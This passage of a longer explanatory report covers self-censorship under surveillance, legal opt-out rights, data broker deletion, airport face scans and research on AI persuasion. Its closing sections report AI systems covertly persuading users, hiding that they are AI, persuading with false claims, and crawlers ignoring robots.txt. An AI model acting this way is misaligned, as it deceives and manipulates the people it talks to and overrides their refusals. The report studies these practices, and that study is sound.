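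The difficulty with silence is the third question, what it costs. Self-censorship means saying less than one wants to in order to avoid punishment. The employee who keeps quiet gives up what she wanted to do, unlike a woman who avoids a camera by taking another street and still gets home. If the boss wanted the jokes to stop, he has succeeded without reading any messages. An analyst who asked only whether silence works would rate highly an office where everyone is afraid to speak, so the analyst also has to ask what people would have said and who needed to hear it.

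People may also stay silent when there is no working system. A camera must work to recognize someone, but a false rumor that software is monitoring the chat can quiet a whole office. Whether people speak depends as much on what they believe about the system as on what it can do.

### A model of who speaks

Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, describe the choice mathematically. An authority, which could be a government, an employer or a social media platform, watches a population and punishes some of what people say. Five quantities matter:

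- Desired dissent (δ, from 0 to 1) is how critical a person would be if she had nothing to fear.
- Boldness (β, above 0) is how much she values speaking her mind compared with avoiding punishment.
- Tolerance (τ, from 0 to 1) is the most dissent that the authority lets pass.
- Surveillance (ν, from 0 to 1) is the chance that the authority notices even the mildest remark.
- Severity (ψ, above 0) is how heavy the punishment is.

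Stronger dissent is easier to notice. If a person expresses an amount a of dissent, the authority notices with probability ν + (1 − ν)a, where ν is the level of surveillance. When ν is 0.2, the authority has a 28% chance of noticing a mild remark (a = 0.1) and is certain to notice the strongest possible protest (a = 1).

Under uniform punishment, everyone the authority catches above its limit gets the same penalty, as when an employer fires anyone who criticizes the company in public. A person who wants to go over the limit then has two sensible choices. She can stop at the limit and be safe, or say everything she wants to and take the risk. Speaking fully gains her β(δ − τ), and the punishment she can expect on average is ψ(ν + (1 − ν)δ). She speaks if the gain is larger:

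β(δ − τ) > ψ(ν + (1 − ν)δ)

Moving the terms with δ to the left gives

δ(β − (1 − ν)ψ) > βτ + νψ

and dividing gives the threshold above which people speak anyway:

δ > (βτ + νψ) / (β − (1 − ν)ψ)

The last step requires β to be greater than (1 − ν)ψ. Otherwise the person never goes over the limit.

Suppose everyone in an office has a boldness of 2, the employer tolerates dissent up to 0.2, and severity is 1.

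| Surveillance | Threshold for speaking anyway |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 |
| 1 (total) | 0.70 |

An employee with a desired dissent of 0.6 gains 0.8 by speaking. At a surveillance level of 0.2, her expected punishment is 0.68, which is less than her gain, so she speaks. If surveillance rises to 0.8, her expected punishment rises to 0.92 and exceeds her gain, so she cuts her dissent back to 0.2, the most her employer tolerates.

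Going from light to total surveillance silences the people between 0.5 and 0.7. Those below 0.2 say what they like in either case, and those above 0.7 speak even under total surveillance, because their protests are so conspicuous that the employer would probably notice them even under light surveillance. To silence them, the employer has to punish more heavily. At a severity of 1.6, the threshold reaches 1 whatever the level of surveillance, and nobody in the office goes over the limit. Software that reads every message cheaply therefore mainly affects moderate critics, at least while the penalty stays the same.

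Daymude and colleagues show that the same formulas apply when people have only estimates of the authority's tolerance, surveillance and severity. Someone who overestimates the surveillance will keep quiet when she could safely have spoken.

### When the punishment grows with the offense

Many authorities punish in proportion, as with a speeding fine that rises with the speed. In the model, the penalty becomes ψ(a − τ), so going further over the limit makes both the penalty and the chance of getting caught larger. Expected punishment is the product of the two, and it eventually rises faster than the satisfaction of speaking. If surveillance is less than total, a person does best to go no further than

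½(τ + (β − νψ) / ((1 − ν)ψ))

With the office's boldness of 2, tolerance of 0.2 and surveillance of 0.2, this point is above 1 at a severity of 1, so proportional punishment silences nobody. At a severity of 2, the point is 0.6. An employee with a desired dissent of 0.5 still says everything she wants to, while one at 0.9 cuts back to 0.6.

The strongest dissenters are therefore the first to hold back, whereas under uniform punishment they are the most likely to speak. They still voice some dissent, at least as much as anyone else. But the sharpest criticism disappears while mild grumbling continues, which could make an outsider think people speak freely. Daymude and colleagues see something similar in China's "lying flat" meme of 2021, which expressed discontent with overwork but stayed mostly in low-stakes parts of the internet.

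### Why early defiance can deter an authority

The authority in the model tries to minimize a total cost that rises with both dissent and punishment. Daymude and colleagues simulated an authority that starts with a moderate policy towards 100,000 people. In each round, it makes a small random change to its tolerance, surveillance or severity, and keeps the change only if the total cost does not rise.

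In a run with an average boldness of 2 and uniform punishment, the authority gave way at first. By about round 250 it tolerated all dissent, because punishing most of the population would have been too great a burden. Then it gradually lowered the limit on what it tolerated, and each time the strongest dissenters held back a little more to stay within it. By round 5,000 the authority had suppressed nearly all dissent and hardly had to punish anyone. When average boldness was 8, it did not find a way to suppress dissent within 5,000 rounds.

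Whether an authority drops a new rule or makes the penalties harsher depends on how hard it is to punish people who disobey. If many people defy the rule, the burden of enforcing it outweighs the benefit, so the authority drops it. But once most people have gone quiet, the authority has few left to punish and can easily impose harsher penalties. People who fall silent before anyone has threatened them make the next restriction easier to impose.

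Early defiance deters only an authority that moves in small steps. Daymude and colleagues prove that for any population, zero tolerance, total surveillance and sufficiently severe threats silence everyone, provided people believe the threats. They also assume that punishing someone burdens the authority as much as it hurts that person. That is doubtful when software finds the posts and an official needs only to cancel a visa. Easier enforcement would make early defiance less of a deterrent.

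The result also doesn't mean that any one person should speak out, because the people who defy a rule early take the punishment while much of the benefit goes to others. Silence may still be the better choice for a foreign student who could lose her visa.

The model also applies regardless of what people say. Daymude and colleagues cite research on the social network Gab, where users posted hate speech at a faster rate once they knew the site tolerated it. Platform rules are meant to produce some self-censorship, so an analyst has to find out what people have stopped saying before counting their silence as a harm.

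### Evidence from Wikipedia and Hong Kong

In June 2013, news reports revealed that the US National Security Agency was monitoring internet communications through a program called PRISM. Visits to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive subjects dropped immediately and significantly, according to a 2016 study by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney that Daymude and colleagues cite. Only public knowledge of the surveillance was new that month. The drop suggests that fear affects what people read as well as what they say.

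Page views are useful because they record what people did, without relying on what they remember or admit. But they don't show why a reader stayed away, or whether she found the same information elsewhere. Comparing traffic before and after one date also can't rule out other causes for a change.

In Penney's later survey, from 2017, personal legal threats and the certainty of government surveillance led to more self-censorship than a law that only set out what was forbidden. Researchers found that after Hong Kong's new national security law, Twitter users there deleted or restricted their accounts, removed old posts and moved away from sensitive topics. The law lowered tolerance and raised severity at the same time, so the study cannot separate their effects.

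### The union surveys in UAW v. State Department

The most detailed recent figures come from a lawsuit that three American unions filed in October 2025 against the State Department, DHS and other agencies. The United Automobile Workers (UAW), the Communications Workers of America (CWA) and the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) allege that the government uses AI and other automated tools to search for views it dislikes in the social media of noncitizens who are lawfully in the country, and threatens to act against their immigration status.

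UAW, CWA and AFT's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) reports the results of surveys each union ran among its members. The unions first asked members whether they already knew of the monitoring, and asked further questions only of those who did.

| | UAW | CWA | AFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | Over 1,000 | 223 | 1,655 |
| Already knew of the monitoring | 770 | 126 | 1,008 |
| Changed their social media activity because of it | 471 (61%) | 41 (33%) | 332 (33%) |
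| Noncitizens who changed their activity | 217 of 257 (84%) | 4 of 9 (44%) | 43 of 54 (80%) |

Among the UAW members, 384 had held back from posting at least once, 178 had removed posts and 122 had deleted accounts. They most often avoided criticizing the Trump administration, followed by criticizing Israel's government or expressing support for Palestinians. Citizens changed their behavior too, and many respondents said they feared for foreign students they knew.

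The individual accounts describe what people lost by staying silent. One permanent resident deleted an X account with too many old posts to check, and made a popular Instagram account private, although people in that line of work find jobs through their online portfolios. They also dropped material on Palestine from their teaching. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which represents the unions, describes a member who decided not to report a claim for unpaid wages. That member may have avoided attention from the government, but the employer kept the money.

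### What the surveys can and cannot show

The 61% figure covers only people who already knew of the monitoring. As a share of everyone who answered, it is at most 47% for the UAW, 20% for the AFT and 18% for the CWA.

Selection bias is a bigger problem. The UAW has nearly a million active and retired members, so about one in a thousand answered. Members who were worried about the monitoring had more reason to take part than members who had never thought about it. A third of the UAW respondents who knew of the monitoring were noncitizens, most of them on student or exchange visas. The unions do not record their members' citizenship, so nobody can adjust the results to match the membership.

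The wording may also have pushed the figures up. The questionnaire called the program "Viewpoint-Driven Monitoring of Non-Citizens' Social Media", which takes for granted what the unions have to prove. Some bias probably runs the other way, since members afraid of being linked to a union may have ignored its survey. The results are good evidence that hundreds of people changed what they do online, but they are a poor guide to how common this is among union members, let alone noncitizens in general.

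The government's lawyers raise a different objection in their *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, 2026). They argue that the unions have not identified any member whom the government has watched or threatened under the program, and that a chilling effect counts as an injury only alongside a specific, present and objective harm. They rely on *Laird v. Tatum*, a 1972 Supreme Court case about people who felt deterred by the mere existence of a government program. They also point out that many members became more active in their unions, which the unions acknowledge.

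The lawyers also argue that the program can't have caused members to withdraw from general union activity, because the unions say the government targets particular views, not that activity. This is a weak account of how people behave. Someone who doesn't know where the limit is will stay well clear of it, and one member told the unions that "even something small could get you in trouble."

Part of the dispute is about how much surveillance there is. US Citizenship and Immigration Services reported 12,502 individual social media checks in the 2025 fiscal year. That is a small number compared with the millions of people the unions say the program covers, although it may leave out automated searches. But officials have said publicly that everyone should be on notice and that the vetting never stops. People who believe them may keep quiet even if nobody has looked at their accounts.

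On October 1, 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the case, as EFF (2026) announced the next day. He found that the unions have standing (a sufficient stake to sue) both for themselves and for their members. In *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration’s Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward*, Femia (2026), one of the unions' lawyers, calls this their first major ruling. The judge has not decided whether the program exists as the unions describe it or whether it is lawful. He ordered the government to answer the complaint by October 16 and set a conference for October 21. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*, last updated on November 14, has no entries after the ruling.

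In January 2026, another federal court accepted that silence can be an injury in itself and likewise refused to dismiss a case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Stanford Daily Publishing Corporation v. Rubio* quotes the order.

### When earlier posts remain

In the model, the authority punishes people only for what they say in the current round. Real authorities can apply today's limit to remarks that were safe when someone made them. Immigration agents arrested Rümeysa Öztürk, a graduate student at Tufts University, in March 2025, a year after she and others published an opinion piece in the student newspaper. According to UAW, CWA and AFT, the article was in DHS's file on her. Agents arrested Badar Khan Suri, a researcher at Georgetown University, the same month, and officials drawing on their file on him cited an article from 2018. Neither could have protected themselves by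 going quiet when the new administration took office. An immigration judge later found that DHS had no legal grounds to deport Öztürk, but agents had already detained her.

Some applicants for immigration benefits have to list every social media account they have used in the past five years. Someone who stops posting today would still have to list her old accounts for years. Deleting her posts would not remove copies that others have made. One UAW member deleted posts about Palestine from an account that was already private and not under their real name, hoping for a "fighting chance" of avoiding trouble.

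### When other people speak

A person who says nothing can still appear in someone else's photograph of a protest, or in a colleague's post thanking her for helping organize it. Software may also use what her friends share to infer what she withholds. Among the UAW respondents, 313 had become less willing to appear in pictures or videos that others might post. A CWA member asked the union to take down anything that showed their face, and stopped going to campus protests because "you never know who is filming what".

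Here, staying silent also meant staying away, because the member could not control what others published and had no other way to stay out of the pictures. The analyst should therefore record keeping quiet and staying away separately, since staying away means giving up more and may be the only one that works.

### When silence is itself a signal

An observer can also learn something from the fact that someone has stopped talking, so silence is safest when many people with nothing to hide are silent too. Suppose 10 of 100 employees oppose a merger, and all 10 leave the group chat when monitoring starts. If 9 of the other 90 also leave, more than half of those who left are opponents, compared with a tenth of the staff. If 60 of the others leave, only one in seven of those who left is an opponent, and leaving reveals much less.

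The government can also make rules that penalize silence. The unions allege that it requires some people renewing visas to make their profiles public, and counts a refusal against them. In the UAW survey, 27 people had made a private account public because of the monitoring, and 22 of them said they feared government action if they didn't. All but one of the 27 had still limited access to what they said online in some other way.

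## Opting out: testing whether a refusal takes effect

Opting out depends on somebody else carrying it out, whereas a woman can take another street, or an employee can keep a joke to herself, without anyone's help. A patient who signs a form refusing the use of her records for research relies on the hospital, its contractors and anyone who already has a copy to comply, and she seldom finds out whether they did.

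People use "opting out" for four different requests. A traveler wants an operator not to process her data at all, for example by scanning her face at an airport. A woman wants a company to delete the address it holds for her. A job applicant wants a human instead of a program to judge his application, or at least an explanation of why it was rejected. An illustrator wants to keep her drawings out of AI training data. Getting one request granted does little to secure the others. Even after a company deletes a woman's address, a landlord's software can still score her application for a flat.

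### What the law offers

The main rights come from the EU and California. Several are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law.

| Request | Main right | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Don't process my data | GDPR, Article 21 | In force |
| Delete my data | GDPR, Article 17 | In force |
| Delete my data | California's deletion platform for data brokers | Brokers have had to act on requests since August 1, 2026 |
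| Don't let a machine decide about me | GDPR, Article 22 | In force |
| Explain the machine's part in a decision | EU AI Act, Article 86 | In force since August 2, 2026, but hard to use before December 2, 2027 |
| Don't let a machine decide about me | California's rules on automated decisions | Businesses already using such systems have until January 1, 2027 |
| Don't train AI on my work | EU copyright directive of 2019, Article 4 | In force |

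Article 21 lets people object to the use of their data when an operator relies on a public task or its own "legitimate interests" instead of their consent. The operator must then stop using the data unless it has compelling grounds that override the person's interests. Only an objection to direct marketing always succeeds. Article 17 lets people demand deletion, for instance when the operator no longer needs the data, but the operator may keep what it needs for a legal duty or a court case.

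Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect them, such as a refusal of credit. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorized by law. An employer can also argue that the article doesn't apply because a recruiter looked at a program's ranking before rejecting someone. The EU's Court of Justice limited this argument in 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

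In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that they would replace the current prohibition, which has limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among member states had dropped the change. The European Parliament had not taken a position when EACCNY, a transatlantic business chamber, summarized the negotiations. The existing rules apply until Parliament and the member states agree.

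Article 86 of the AI Act entitles "any affected person" to an explanation when an operator bases a decision on a high-risk AI system and the decision seriously affects them, but it gives them no right to refuse. High-risk uses include hiring, education, border control and access to essential services. The article applies from August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, and amendments that the EU adopted in June 2026 did not change it. But the same amendments postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. For the uses listed above, these rules now apply from December 2, 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

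An applicant who asks for an explanation today may therefore hear that no hiring system counts as high-risk yet. Waiting may not help either, because under the amended text from the Council of the EU (2026), the Act covers high-risk systems that were on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A résumé scanner that an employer bought in 2026 and never significantly changed could stay outside the Act permanently. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Digital Policy Alert records that the amendments also reset the date for Article 26(11), which requires operators to tell people when a high-risk system is helping to decide about them.

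California's rules, approved in September 2025, cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare in which a program fully or largely replaces human judgment. A business must notify people beforehand and let them opt out, but it can refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. For hiring, it can also refuse if the program only assesses how well people would do the job, works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate, so the applicant may not be able to avoid the scanner in California either.

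### Five questions for a refusal

The seven questions from the general test still apply, but "Does it work?" is too coarse for a request that somebody else has to carry out. An analyst can split it into five:

1. Does the operator tell people that they may refuse, while they still can?
2. Can they refuse on the spot?
3. Can they live with the alternative?
4. Does the refusal reach every copy of the data?
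5. Does it last?

The best way to find out whether a refusal takes effect is to try one. The analyst, or a volunteer, notes how long it took, what the operator demanded and what happened next. To trace copies of their data, they can give the operator an email address that they use nowhere else. If another company later writes to that address, the operator has probably shared or leaked it. Under the GDPR, they can request a copy of everything the operator holds about them, once after the refusal and again some months later.

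Research on notices and choices shows what to look for in the first two questions. *UsersFirst in Practice* (Li, Wang and colleagues) cites a study by Habib and colleagues, which found that websites put deletion and opt-out options in inconsistent places, with missing information and broken links. It also cites other researchers' finding that cookie banners often make refusing much harder than agreeing. The paper sorts such failures into 28 types under four headings: people can't find the choice, can't understand it, don't get the choice they need, or face a design that steers them towards giving up more data.

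The researchers tested this checklist on 26 people with work experience or graduate training in privacy, using two invented cases about a customer named Chloe. In one, she lets an eyewear app scan her face so she can try on glasses virtually, and later tries to withdraw her consent but fails. In the other, she uses a smart TV. Participants who had the checklist found more than twice as many relevant problems in one case and 50% more in the other, without a corresponding rise in wrong answers. The comparison somewhat favored the checklist, because the researchers had used it to decide which answers were right. They also told participants to consider only Chloe, so the test provides little evidence about problems affecting a guest whom the TV overhears.

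An analyst answering the question about copies has to include what the operator has inferred. Wei, Carney and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Defense to Advocacy* that privacy laws concentrate on the moment of collection and only weakly regulate what AI infers afterwards. In one of their examples, a store correctly records that someone bought cheap alcohol, and a program infers that he is a financial risk. He can have a false record corrected, but he has little power to challenge a conclusion drawn from a true one. Wei and colleagues grant that the GDPR partly covers such profiling, but they consider those provisions narrow and hard to use. If the store deletes the purchase record but keeps the risk score, his refusal has only partly taken effect.

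### Refusing a face scan at an American airport

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) scans faces at more than 250 US airports. At the checkpoint, a camera photographs the traveler and software compares the picture with the one on her ID. Unlike the scans by immigration agents described earlier, this one is optional for everyone, according to AARP's *Can You Refuse a Face Scan at the Airport?* If a traveler declines, an officer checks her ID by eye.

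Few travelers seem to learn at the airport that they can opt out of the scans. *Comply to Fly?* (Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, 2025) reports a survey by the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against harm from AI. Hundreds of travelers described trips through 91 airports between March 2024 and June 2025. Among respondents, 99% said no officer had told them they could opt out, and nearly three in four said they had received no notice of the scans.

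The respondents chose to take part, so the survey probably overrepresents people with a grievance, as the unions' surveys may. They found it on the group's website, on social media or in newsletters, and it was part of a campaign that also told people about their right to refuse.

As a rough calculation, suppose that travelers whom an officer had told about the choice were one-tenth as likely as others to fill in the survey. The 1% who reported being told would then stand for about 9% of all travelers, so officers would still be failing to tell more than 90%. The figure for notices is much less secure, because if travelers who received a notice were also one-tenth as likely to respond, the quarter or so who received one would stand for more than three quarters of all travelers.

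TSA describes its face recognition program as voluntary. AARP explains that signs should inform travelers of the choice, but that some travelers report not seeing any. If TSA relies on signs, an officer who says nothing about the choice may not be violating its policy. But a traveler who cannot see the sign or read English may never learn they can refuse. The federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board counted 97 complaints to TSA that mentioned face recognition between May 2023 and February 2024. This may be an undercount, because TSA's complaint system had no category for such complaints.

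Whether she can refuse on the spot depends partly on the officer. AARP quotes Zach Varnell, a cybersecurity expert who has declined every domestic scan since they began. He stands to one side of the camera and asks to opt out, and on his last flight the officer checked his license without delay or argument. Buolamwini and colleagues report that some other travelers met hostility. Varnell knew the rule and what to say, but a traveler who is unsure of her rights has to challenge someone who could make her miss her flight.

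The manual check is a tolerable alternative for most people, but perhaps not for everyone. In a 2022 survey of transgender Americans, 59% of those with an ID said none of their IDs listed the gender they wanted. Some of them may prefer a machine to an officer who studies the card and asks questions.

A refusal at the checkpoint applies only to that camera. On an international flight, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) may still scan her face at the gate and compare the picture with government records. US citizens can refuse this scan too, but most other travelers cannot. CBP's policy is to delete citizens' pictures within 12 hours. An aviation security researcher told AARP that the checkpoint picture lasts roughly until the next person steps up, although TSA's website mentions an exception for limited testing.

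The government keeps a traveler's passport photograph even if she refuses face recognition, but refusing means it has one fewer picture of her that could be leaked. In 2019, a breach exposed images of 184,000 travelers from a face recognition trial by DHS, the parent department of TSA and CBP.

The refusal also lasts for only one trip, and she has to repeat it at every checkpoint. TSA used the scans at 16 airports in 2023 and plans to extend them to more than 430. Buolamwini and colleagues point out that no statute prevents further expansion, and that in February 2025 DHS took a directive on overseeing the program off its website. Travelers can refuse for now, but those who haven't read about the choice before they reach the camera may never know they have it.

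### When 500 brokers hold the same record

Deleting information completely gets harder as the number of copies grows. Data brokers collect and sell information about people who never gave it to them directly. Suppose 500 brokers hold the new address of the woman who left her violent partner, and each has a 95% chance of deleting it on request. On average, 500 × 0.05 = 25 of them would still hold the address. If the brokers act independently, the chance that all 500 delete it is 0.95⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 140 billion.

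| Chance that each broker complies | Brokers still holding the record, on average | Chance that none does |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | Practically zero |
| 95% | 25 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 61% |

Removing 95% of the copies is a good result if she only wants fewer marketing calls, but a single remaining copy is enough for her former partner if he is willing to try one site after another.

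Until recently, she would have had to contact each broker herself. About 150 of the roughly 570 brokers in California's registry reported receiving no deletion requests in their latest reporting year (Bloomberg Government, *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests*). Some brokers made the process hard. Reporters found 35 whose deletion pages contained code to keep the pages out of Google's results (Jackson, 2026, *California's Privacy Delete Button*). California's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, has settled allegations that an Iowa broker demanded unnecessary information from people who wanted to opt out (Law360, *Calif. Agency Reveals 1st Privacy Action Against Data Broker*).

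In 2025, Elina van Kempen and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, sent requests to all 543 brokers then in the state's registry, and more than 40% never replied. The requests were to see data, not delete it, but the result suggests that 95% was far too optimistic for the old system. Some that did reply asked for personal details they had not previously held.

California now offers a single form, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains the process:

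1. A resident enters details such as her name, email address and phone number. DROP immediately turns them into scrambled codes, called hashes.
2. Each broker downloads the hashes, scrambles its own records in the same way and looks for matches.
3. If it finds one, it has to delete her information within 45 days, apart from what the law lets it keep.
4. It reports the result, which she can look up.
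5. If it collects her information again later, it has to delete that too.

The last step makes a DROP request more durable than a letter to each broker. Brokers have to check the platform at least every 45 days, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *DROP Is Now Live*. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Steps to Address California’s Intricate DROP Mandates As Data Broker Cases Grow* mentions a newly passed law that shortens the cycle to 30 days. A request also covers data held by a broker's contractors, according to CalPrivacy's *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP)*.

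Of the results, only "deleted" means that a broker has removed any of her data. "Exempted" means that the broker found her and may lawfully keep the data, such as data from a public record. "Opted out of sale" means that her details matched several people, so the broker may still hold her record but can't sell it. "Not found" can mean that the broker has nothing on her, or that it holds her data only under an email address she didn't enter.

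By early October 2026, about 550,000 Californians had signed up for DROP. CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) reports that for 99% of them, at least one broker had deleted information, and for 70%, at least 100 brokers had. These numbers are large given that brokers started processing requests only on August 1. But compliance rates can't be calculated from them, because nobody outside the brokers knows how many held each person's data. If 400 brokers had a person's address, 100 deletions would still leave it with the other 300.

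White reports in *CalPrivacy discusses DROP enforcement, data broker fee hike* that 30% of registered brokers began processing requests in the first week. That figure measures how promptly they started, and the rest still had time to meet the 45-day limit. Brokers also report their own deletion results. Independent audits begin in 2028 and will take place every three years. One reason to want them sooner is that CalPrivacy's investigators have seen brokers give incorrect information in their registrations, as its *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) warns.

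DROP also doesn't delete copies of data that brokers have already sold, though brokers must disclose whether they shared data in the past year with the federal government, law enforcement or developers of generative AI. The woman in hiding should therefore use DROP, then search for herself on the sites her former partner would try, and repeat the search every few months.

### Telling AI crawlers to stay away

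The illustrator who wants to keep her drawings out of AI training relies mainly on a text file called robots.txt. A website's owner uses it to list which crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, may read which parts of the site. The convention dates from 1994, when it was used mostly to manage search engines. A crawler can ignore the file. To enforce the refusal, the owner has to recognize and block the crawler, which is hard if it is disguised as an ordinary browser.

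EU law gives opt-out signals some force. The copyright directive lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the rights holder has reserved that use. For online works, the reservation must be machine-readable. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise that their crawlers will follow robots.txt.

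TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI crawlers, reported that AI bots ignored robots.txt in about 13% of their requests in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% in the last quarter of 2024. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem, and the figures are more than a year old. They could be too low, since they miss bots that nobody recognized. They also don't measure how often developers train on protected works, because some bots fetch a page only to answer one user's question.

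Even a crawler that always obeys the file may collect the illustrator's work against her wishes. If she runs her own website, she controls its file, but a fan who reposts a drawing elsewhere puts it under another site's rules. The man with debts has less control, because the forum decides whether crawlers may read his posts. It may even license them to AI companies, as Reddit did with Google and OpenAI in 2024. He can refuse only by not posting, which means going without the forum's advice.

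A new line in robots.txt applies only to later crawler visits. Like deleting an old post, it does not affect existing copies or models already trained on them.

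## Targeted persuasion: avoiding, noticing and resisting influence

An AI system can try to change someone's mind without asking permission or revealing that it is AI, so the person may not get the chance to refuse that a traveler has when asked for a face scan. Suppose a campaign uses an AI agent to text a voter about a local rent-control measure. If she replies, the agent argues with her for as long as she likes. The campaign is the operator, and the voter is an affected person. Fraudsters use the same skills to get money by deceit, but this campaign only wants her vote.

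A person whom an AI agent is trying to persuade can protect herself in three ways. She can avoid being reached, for instance by blocking unknown numbers. She can notice that someone is trying to persuade her. Or she can hold her view once the conversation has started, by checking claims and arguing back. Holding her view means not giving way for reasons she would reject if she saw them clearly. She can still change her mind, since the agent may have a good argument.

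| Question | Not being reached | Noticing the attempt | Holding her view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does she know of it? | Yes | Only if she knows that AI can hold such a conversation | Yes, but she may not notice when it fails |
| Do the rules permit it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What does it cost? | Messages she would have wanted | Suspicion of real people | Time spent checking claims |
| Does it work? | Yes, on any channel she can block | Poorly, if she has only the text to go on | Partly, and better if she knows what the agent is for |
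| Does it draw attention? | Rarely | Yes, if she accuses a real person of being a bot | No |
| Does it depend on others? | On whoever has her number | On the campaign, which may hide what it is doing | On reliable sources to check against |
| Does it cover data the operator already holds? | No, the campaign already has her number | No, old posts can help an agent pass as someone like her | No, old posts may suggest which arguments to use |

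### AI against debaters and canvassers

It is hard to hold on to a view when a current AI model is trying to change it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it for a median of 14 minutes with a human or an AI model, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

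The human debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, got about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for a second round after practicing against the AI that had beaten them.

| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, compared with the control group |
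|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | 13–14 points |

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI model or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for Save the Children, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

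The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was inaccurate. So a voter who trusts herself to spot a weak argument may be relying on a skill that most people lack in a fast conversation.

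In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. But a campaign that reaches people the week before a vote only needs its effect to last until they vote.

### Eight weeks of hints and one conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to have these conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a persuader has to wait for a suitable moment in the conversation. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. For the first four weeks, the chatbot did not try to persuade them.

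For the next eight weeks, some participants used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The rest used an ordinary version. At the end, some of those who had used the ordinary version had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

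The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. If the question had been a yes-or-no vote, support would have moved by about 1 percentage point after the covert argument and 21 points after the open conversation. The 1-point estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

The tenfold gap arose partly because many people in the covert group never saw the argument. Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Velez and colleagues estimate that even people who did receive the argument moved by only 0.068 standard deviations. Missed exposure therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the gap, and the weakness of a passing remark for a factor of about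 five. The covert chatbot's sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot.

Together, the two experiments suggest that the voter's best protection is to avoid a long conversation. Reading the campaign's first text probably won't change her opinion much, but fifteen minutes of exchanging replies could change it a lot. She can protect herself this way without being skilled at judging arguments or knowing who sent the message.

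The small covert effect shouldn't reassure her too much, because it is averaged over everyone contacted, including the many who never engage. Suppose the campaign texts 100,000 people and 2% of them (an invented figure) have a full conversation. If each conversation is as effective as the open one, the campaign gains about 420 supporters. That is under half a percent of the people it contacted, but about one in five of those who talked. Paying canvassers to hold 2,000 conversations would be expensive, but an AI agent can hold them all at once.

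The covert test also used only one way of reaching people. A company that hides arguments in a chatbot risks losing customers, and participants in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased and less willing to keep using it. A campaign that texts strangers doesn't run that risk. Many Americans also have no firm opinion on basic income, so Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more divisive issues.

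### The Reddit experiment

It is difficult for people to avoid a conversation with an AI when they think they are talking to another person. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People on the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their view.

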